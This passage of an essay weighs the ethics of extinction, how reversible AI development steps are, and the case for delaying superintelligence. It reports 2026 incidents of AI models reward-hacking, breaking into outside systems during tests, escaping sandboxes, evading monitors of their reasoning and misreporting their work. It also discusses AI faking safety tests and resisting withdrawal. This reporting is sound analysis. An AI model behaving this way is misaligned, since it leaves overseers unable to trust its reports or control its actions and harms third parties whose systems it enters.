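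The sterilization results fit the first part of that explanation less well. The American figure was not significantly higher than in the basic version. Even in Britain, slightly more than half of participants thought making 80 percent of people sterile was the greater step, although nobody died in either case. They may have been thinking of the distress of people who wanted children, or given little weight to future lives. In the preliminary study, participants were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

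The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking at the start, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version. But this exclusion doesn't explain the main result, because among all the British participants, about 19 percent sided with Parfit in the basic version and 67 percent in the utopia version.

Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 percent thought the step to extinction was greater in the basic version and 95 percent in the utopia version. This suggests that the question measures something that matters to people's choices, but the result can't show whether the belief led them to the cause or the reverse.

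In the public samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to side with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards his view, but say this needs more research. The reminder is ambiguous evidence for the same idea, because participants may have considered something they had overlooked, or they may have inferred which answer the researchers wanted.

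In a blog post about the results, Schubert describes lay opinion on extinction as relatively unstable. Most people disagree with Parfit, but that majority disappears when they hear about a good future, so lay opinion is weak evidence for either side of the moral question. The survey also tests only whether people think extinction is a much *larger* loss. A participant who thought humanity was unique and irreplaceable, but that the deaths of 80 percent of people were worse, would count as disagreeing with Parfit.

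### Repair and unmatchable badness

Extinction ends all repair, almost by definition. This doesn't obviously make the resulting world worse, because nobody would be left to need help, while the survivors of the war that kills 99 percent of people would need a great deal of it. For people deciding whether to take the risk, the chance to correct mistakes later is already part of the value of the future they might lose.

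Kaczmarek and Beard give a further reason why the end of repair matters. If we owe something to past generations, extinction would leave that obligation forever unmet. Knutzen's argument can be extended in a similar way, since humanity has not finished the long effort to undo old injustices. An unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dictatorship could also leave these tasks unfinished, so this consideration doesn't apply only to extinction.

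These arguments give little support to the claim that extinction is worse than any number of deaths. If humanity went through a thousand wars that each killed 7.92 billion people, and recovered completely every time, 7.92 trillion people would die. Someone who accepted the claim would have to prefer this history, or one with a million such wars, to one in which a single generation painlessly died out. If they also gave tiny probabilities their full weight, they would have to let billions die to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion.

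The argument from future lives can't show that extinction is worse than any number of deaths, because it puts deaths and lost future lives on the same scale. Even if extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a large enough number of deaths would be worse. Frick and Scheffler don't support the claim either. Fanciullo expects them to agree that enough misery could outweigh humanity's value, and if it could, it would be odd if no number of deaths could.

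Parfit comes closest to such a claim when discussing the best things in life, such as great art and close relationships. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, he explored the idea that losing one of these would be a change for the worse even if it brought people a great net benefit. He called this view "crazy," though he later defended a more moderate version, on which enough excellent lives might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Extinction would end music and friendship, but the 7.92 billion people who die in the war with survivors lose them too. Parfit's idea separates excellent lives from mediocre ones, so it is a stronger argument against a permanent descent into drab lives than for treating extinction as worse than any number of deaths.

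The best-supported difference is therefore the size of the loss. Extinction is a larger loss if the future would be good, if survivors of a lesser disaster would probably recover, and if lives that never begin count for at least a little. Frick gives the clearest reason to think that extinction also destroys something unique, and Scheffler, Knutzen, and Kaczmarek and Beard add some support. Someone who rejects the argument from future lives can still accept Frick's reason, but nobody has yet shown how many deaths it should outweigh.

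## Which steps in AI development can be undone

AI developers decide to start a training run, let their staff use the resulting model, sell access to it or publish it, rather than deciding directly to cause extinction or lock-in. They can undo some of these steps within minutes, but they can never undo others.

### From a training run to wide dependence

A training run adjusts a model's weights over weeks or months, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had started finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks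 and resumed, losing three days of training.

That is about as complete as reversal gets in AI development. Other steps leave more behind.

| Step | What reversing it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Stopping the computers and returning to a checkpoint, or deleting the model | What staff learned, and anything the model did outside during training |
| Internal use | Closing staff access and checking the model's work | Mistakes nobody finds |
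| Access through the company's servers | Closing accounts or switching off the service | Answers that users kept |
| Publication of a method | Limiting the chips or data needed to use it | The knowledge itself |
| Theft of weights | Finding and destroying every copy | Possibly a hidden copy |
| Release of weights | Persuading or forcing everyone who has a copy to delete it | Almost certainly some copies |
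| Wide economic dependence | Rebuilding the skills and equipment that AI replaced | Harm done during the return |

In 2026, OpenAI reversed its internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The model had failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. But if a model has written part of a company's software, switching the model off doesn't remove that code.

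A published method is harder to take back, because readers remember it. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and Google could not have stopped its rivals from using it afterward. A government can still restrict the chips needed to apply a method. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running one, such restrictions make publishing a method somewhat less final than releasing a finished model.

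### Why nobody can recall released weights

When someone uses a hosted model, the company runs it on its own computers and sends back an answer, so the user never receives the weights. The company can close a user's account, add a filter or shut the model down for everybody.

Someone who downloads the weights needs only suitable hardware and freely available software to run the model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in under half an hour over a one-gigabit connection. The model runs without contacting its developer, who cannot switch it off. Users can also easily remove the developer's safeguards by leaving out any separate filter and training the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

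Suppose the developer asks 1,000 people to delete their copies, and each is 99 percent likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that every copy disappears is about 1 in 23,000. Each faulty car returned in a recall makes the roads a little safer, but deleting 999 of 1,000 copies of a file achieves much less because the last holder can supply everyone again.

If a thief keeps stolen weights to himself, police who catch him quickly might recover the only copy, but they could hardly be sure of it. A model's weights need guarding even if its developer never sells access to it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built such a private model, which is more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and that its computing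 clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, but these measures can't help once weights have been stolen.

Withdrawing hosted access isn't a perfect remedy either. A hacker keeps the attack code he has already obtained, and a rival may have trained its own model on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation.

For some people, the permanence of a released model is an advantage. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it even if a foreign company raises its prices or closes its service. The danger from a released model may fall over time as engineers repair the software flaws it can exploit, or rise as people give it better tools.

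### Official policy on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the result as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its policy chapter, *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, compares restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA advised the government not to restrict the weights.

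*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, as summarized by the Benton Institute, recommends that officials monitor how long open models take to match the abilities of leading proprietary ones, and be ready to restrict access if the evidence calls for it.

This keeps the government's options open for future models, but not for models that people have already downloaded. Whether it works depends heavily on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. Suppose officials need six months to discover that a hosted model helps people make weapons. If open models are a year behind, officials have another six months to act before anyone can download something comparable. If open models are only four months behind, people will be able to download something comparable two months before officials discover the problem.

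Later US policy has been even more favorable to open models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, left developers to decide whether to release weights and called for federal support for open models. The European Union's AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. It also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall could stop hosted access and official downloads, but it could not retrieve copies people already had.

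In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Any such switch could only work on computers controlled by someone bound by the law.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, of its latest models intended for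 release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the paper was published.

The company was also cautious because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to agree to slow the release of its own model because of cyber risks.

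The pause was partial and fairly short. In another statement, OpenAI said it "did not halt all research". *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. The pause was also expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing being monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought investigating the hack had probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing.

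Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. For several weeks it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August both kinds of test were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed, with new software to detect attempts to escape. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a software update.

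OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they had used, cut off internet access and resumed on 1 October.

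Outsiders have not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

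In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. OpenAI said this was separate from the training pause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* adds that the company hoped to build later models on the same base, so it kept most of what it had built despite giving up the launch.

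Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra also leaves obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, a fault similar to one of those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause.

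### What had already happened outside the companies

Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Rai mentions an experimental model that accessed an Australian health system database. OpenAI can stop the model and help close the security gap it used, but if any records had spread, nobody could make them private again.

Companies also have to notice a problem before they can reverse it. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Deleting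 a malicious package from a public software library doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

### How reversible steps add up

Suppose ten developers have similar models and offer only hosted access. Any of them could withdraw its service at any time. But if each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of releasing its weights or having them stolen, the chance that this happens to at least one developer is 40 percent within a year and 79 percent within three. The others could still switch off their own models, but similar capabilities would remain available.

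Competition also makes it harder to hold back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI had slowed down, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut and charged developers 20 percent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. The timing doesn't prove that competition drove the release, but a company under such pressure has a reason to keep its pauses short.

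Buildings and equipment create a different kind of commitment. OpenAI also announced in *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter about its pause, that it had joined an AI infrastructure project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. A two-week pause hardly affects such a project, but a permanent halt could leave investors with equipment worth far less than they paid for it and threaten the 2,500 long-term jobs the project is supposed to support. Money already spent is not in itself a good reason to continue, but investors and workers would probably lobby to keep the site in use, as Breyer expected people to do once Maine had built its causeway.

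Dependence on AI can build up even if nobody resists going back. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draft reports on scans while its radiologists check them. At this point the hospital could return to the old arrangement within a week. Later it leaves the night scans to the system, then stops training new radiologists because there is too little work for them. At each stage the managers could undo the latest change by hiring a night shift or reopening the training posts. But after the older radiologists retire, nobody is left to teach new ones, and if other hospitals have done the same, there is nobody to hire.

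The hospital could still switch the system off, but its patients might then wait years for reliable diagnoses. Going back has become prohibitively difficult, although no single step made it so. Anyone judging whether such a change is reversible therefore needs to consider how hard it would be to undo all the steps together, including those taken by other hospitals. The hospital could make going back easier by training a few radiologists every year and having them read some scans unaided. If governments came to depend on AI in the same way, the result could be political lock-in.

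### Systems that could resist withdrawal

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training or shelved a release in 2026, they controlled the computers on which the models ran, and they describe no model that prevented them from stopping it. These cases are good evidence that a company can withdraw a product, but no evidence that anyone could reverse the creation of a system able to resist withdrawal. If a system copied its weights to computers elsewhere, its developer would face the same problem as if someone had stolen the weights, except that the system might hide or defend the copies.

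Some of the companies' findings bear on how soon this could matter. OpenAI had told the agents that escaped during its exercise to try to escape, and it found no route to the internet that they could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that watches its models' tasks and can stop them, but its usefulness depends on the monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed.

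None of this shows that any current model could resist withdrawal. But building a more capable system and trying to switch it off isn't a safe way to test whether it could resist. If the attempt failed, the developer might still have an earlier checkpoint, but restoring it wouldn't stop copies already running elsewhere.

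## Irreversible losses from building AI and from waiting

If nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would let people switch it off, developers could wait until they understand such systems better. People who favour waiting often argue that a government that delays superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every kind of thinking, can end the delay next year, but nobody could correct the mistake if a developer built it too early and it killed everyone. Their opponents answer that people die every day during a delay, and that those deaths are also irreversible.

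### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They think the central difficulty is a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, so engineers can learn from their mistakes. Afterwards, it is strong enough to do both, and whatever made it safe has to keep working in conditions nobody could test in advance. Steven Adler points out in a review of the book that a failed attempt would also kill the other scientists who could have carried on the work.

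*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to a space probe that fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked through a valve into the pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Each probe is custom-built, so each mission can go wrong in a new way, though engineers who lose a probe can at least build another.

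People might still get a warning. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that a system with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger AI systems to replace it. But people who survived that attempt would not know how a system with a 95 percent chance of success would behave.

A critical review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These are fair objections to the claim that doom is nearly certain. But the asymmetry argument needs only a much smaller risk, as Häggström (2025) tries to show in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal as the bridge begins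 to lift. Any sane passenger would decline the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Some risk is unavoidable, so Häggström considers how much to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction to continue AI development, and proposed calling such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

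Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that even a 10 percent risk of extinction is unacceptable. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took more than 10^24. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

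Governments also have a reason to decide soon whether to halt AI development. They can enforce a halt as long as training AI requires thousands of specialised chips that a few companies make. If the chips spread, or better algorithms reduce the need for them, a halt may become impossible to enforce. Governments that let development continue while they decide could therefore lose the option of stopping it.

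### The deaths during a delay

In the taxi example, refusing is easy because the passengers would gain only five minutes. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, a 1 percent risk might be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks humanity is in roughly that position. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and he thinks superintelligence might cure both.

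Yudkowsky argues in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false choice, because people could take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits later. That is true of humanity, but someone with six months to live would die before the benefits came.

Suppose superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore save lives overall if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A cut of 1 percentage point, for example, would save 82 million people on average, compared with the 60 million who would die during the delay.

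The number of deaths caused by a delay does not depend much on the assumption that death would end at once. If cures took ten years to spread, a year's delay would push their spread back by a year and lead to about as many extra deaths. A smaller cut in risk would be enough to break even if the remaining risk were high, since the people who die waiting might have died in the launch anyway. If launching after the delay still carried a 50 percent risk, the delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points.

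The break-even point is also lower if AI might not bring such a benefit. If there is only a 30 percent chance that a surviving humanity would get these cures from AI, cutting extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. Counting years of life can lower the break-even point further, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would give each of the 60 million only five more years. The delay would mean the loss of 300 million years of life, while in an extinction 8.2 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 328 billion in total. A cut of 0.1 points would then justify the delay. But if AI would make the old young again and let everyone live for centuries, an 85-year-old would lose nearly as much by dying as a child, and the break-even point would return to about 0.7 points.

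The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If their lives count at all, extinction is a much larger loss and a delay is easier to justify.

### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom also deliberately asks only what would be best for people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which implies about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

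This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. People may also care less about distant years. With Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 percent a year and no improvement in the quality of life, his formulas give a limit of about 44 percent even if people would live for 1,400 years. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and he builds some of this reluctance into his later models.

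In practice people can also launch later. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. At t*, another year of safety work would save only as much life as another year of ordinary deaths would cost. The formula gives these delays.

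| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay in building AI makes sense when the starting risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate rate. If the work hardly reduces the risk, people gain little by waiting, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, they don't have to wait long.

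However, Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At a rate of 1/40, 2.5 percent of people, or 205 million, die in the first year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The constant rate gets the average remaining lifespan right, but today's population is fairly young, so most of its deaths are still decades away. If we put the actual rate of 0.7 percent into his formula, the 8-month delay in the table becomes more than 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but it is probably closer to the truth. So even someone who accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions could favour a delay of several years in cases where the best delay in his model is a few months.

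He thinks some years of waiting are more useful than others. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress in the first months, then slower progress as they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

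### One percentage point of safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the same kind of delay but included future people. He estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies would prevent at least a hundred trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses everything. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the rough calculation about people now alive, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 16 months.

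The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one already said that people who care only about the living have more reason to hurry. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective, and that this work "might never get done".

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angry about that omission. He thinks Bostrom can always tell critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers read the paper as advice. He also objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's own years and well-being. Most people want more than that, including a world that continues after them, and Häggström expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss how people care about one another,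 but he concludes that old people's love for the young and young people's love for the old roughly cancel out. That argument can't account for people's concern for descendants who don't exist yet.

Decker makes a blunter case for haste in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that since everyone is going to die anyway, extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He would accept a substantial risk of extinction to develop AGI, which he considers the only plausible way to avoid death.

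But the timing of a death matters a great deal. If everyone died tomorrow, the people now alive would lose about 328 billion years of life in total. Decker replies that the dead can't mind being dead. If that makes extinction unimportant, it also makes dying of old age unimportant, and it is hard to see why anyone should run a large risk to prevent it. He could say that living people want to go on living, but that is as good a reason not to kill them as it is to look for a cure for ageing. Bostrom's argument is better because he treats death as a serious loss whether it comes from extinction or from ageing.

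### What people could learn by waiting

A delay reduces the risk only if people use the time to make systems safer or to find out how dangerous they are. In one of Bostrom's models, people start with no idea which of seven values the risk has, from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. They can then run tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. If the system passed one test at the outset, their estimate would fall to about 20 percent. They would launch sooner after several passes and wait longer after several failures, which works better than any fixed launch date. The planner has the same reason to leave the valley alone for a period.

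Häggström's 2025 paper gives a reason to distrust such tests. A capable system that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. The testers could rely on the result only if they already knew that the system was unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what they wanted to find out. In Bostrom's model, tests are noisy but the system never fakes a pass. If it could, a longer series of passes might only make people more confident in a dangerous system. Testers might need to learn how to inspect a system's goals directly, and nobody knows how many years that would take.

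*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a different kind of learning. A new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a constant hazard rate of 10 percent per year. The probability that it is dangerous falls to about 27 percent after ten years without a disaster and about 5 percent after thirty. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, beginning with the industries where it could do least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

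When a new technology would make the economy grow faster, the best policy can be to adopt it more slowly. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters, which is much the same reasoning Bostrom used in 2003.

Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. If people discover harms by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner and lets regulators respond. For example, researchers would need some schools to use chatbots before they could measure the effects on schoolchildren's essays. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms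 from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, adds that learning through adoption helps much less if nobody can reverse the rollout. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause.

For lost jobs or disinformation, small experiments seem clearly better than either a ban or a rush, but they suit superintelligence much less well. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption works because an industry that hasn't adopted the technology escapes the damage. If a single system could kill everyone, people who had never used it would die too, however few companies had deployed it. The only useful experiments would be on systems too weak to do this, and their results might not hold for stronger ones.

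### When a rival won't wait

The planner in the valley had no competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds a competitor to the usual theory of irreversible investment and finds that waiting can lose all its value.

In a simplified example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and whoever deploys first runs a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 1,000. A developer that goes first has an 80 percent chance of winning the prize and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so on average it gets 80 − 200 = −120. If it waits and its rival goes first, it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it averages −200. It therefore does better by going first. If each would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe, the averages become −1,920 and −2,000. The advantage of going first is still 80, because both developers suffer the catastrophe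 whoever causes it.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is his term for the cases in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Racing for the prize would be worthwhile on average if the possible loss were 100 and ruinous if it were 1,000, but nobody has any more reason to stop at the higher figure. Tan thinks that making developers personally liable, or making the winner share the prize, could change this, but he expects that smaller disasters would not.

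The result depends on each developer believing that its rival will deploy whatever happens. Suppose instead that if one developer holds back, there is some chance that the other will too, and that both get 0 if they do. A worse catastrophe then gives developers much more reason to hold back. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000, holding back is better when that chance is above 40 percent, but if the loss is 10,000, a chance of just over 4 percent is enough. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers can keep an agreement to cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that his model describes a race already under way.

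The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't quite fit Tan's prediction, since they followed accidents that killed nobody, but neither company gave up the race. His model explains well why one company's restraint is fragile and shows how much depends on whether companies can check that their rivals have stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

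### A pause that never ends

Ending a delay could be as hard politically as removing Maine's causeway. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could harden into a "permaban". He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer. This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent, because each new group of people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, and could have its own good reasons to wait.

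If only existing lives are counted, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent weakens the case for pausing. Suppose launching after a one-year pause would carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. A pause certain to end on time would be worthwhile if launching today carried a risk above 10.7 percent. With a 5 percent chance that the pause became permanent, launching today would have to carry a risk above 15.1 percent. The 60 million deaths during the year raise the threshold by 0.7 percentage points, and the possible permanent ban raises it by another 4.4.

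This treats a permanent ban as just as bad as extinction, because everyone now alive eventually dies in either case. Only someone who expected AI to extend lifespans enormously, and who gave no weight to later generations, could accept that. Under a ban, people would live out their ordinary lives and have children, who could repeal it. Humanity could therefore still reverse a century-long ban, even though it would be irreversible for nearly everyone now alive. A ban would be permanent for humanity only if something locked it in, such as a world authority that nobody could remove.

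The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who pauses. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses up its lead taking extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue development elsewhere. But a rival can easily defeat a pause that is easy to end. A fixed expiry date, like the one Jefferson proposed for constitutions, could reduce the risk of permanence. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until development is safe. That is a sensible aim, but the condition is hard to verify, and people who profited from the ban could always say that nobody had met it.

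Bostrom lists other ways a pause could fail. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. And if chips and algorithms kept improving, progress after the pause could be dangerously sudden. He stresses that his models don't support any particular policy without an assessment of such risks.

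### The 2026 dispute over pace

By the autumn of 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI systems were asking for a slower pace. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for external evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

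This was a noticeable change of emphasis from Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ended with the words "We have no time to lose." Häggström had criticised that essay for describing an almost overwhelming array of dangers while insisting that pushing ahead was the only option.

Others opposed slowing down. The Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

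Amodei's request was much weaker than the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, and it carries less danger of a permanent ban. It could also help with the problem in Tan's model, because evaluators working inside rival companies might give each company some reason to believe that the others are holding back. But only Anthropic and OpenAI had made that promise, and a company outside the arrangement could still race ahead.

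### For whom waiting is reversible

Opponents of delay are right that waiting, like building AI, can cause irreversible losses. For an 85-year-old who would otherwise have received a cure, a ten-year delay is as final as extinction, and nothing done afterwards could compensate her.

The asymmetry does hold for humanity as a whole. People can still build superintelligence after a mistaken delay, although many of those who needed it will have died, whereas a mistaken launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct it. This favours waiting only while people can still end the delay and might learn from it, so it supports a renewable pause much better than an indefinite ban. Its weight also depends on how much future generations matter. For someone who cares only about people now alive, the survival of later decision-makers has no value in itself, and the choice depends on how quickly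 safety work reduces the risk compared with how quickly people die.

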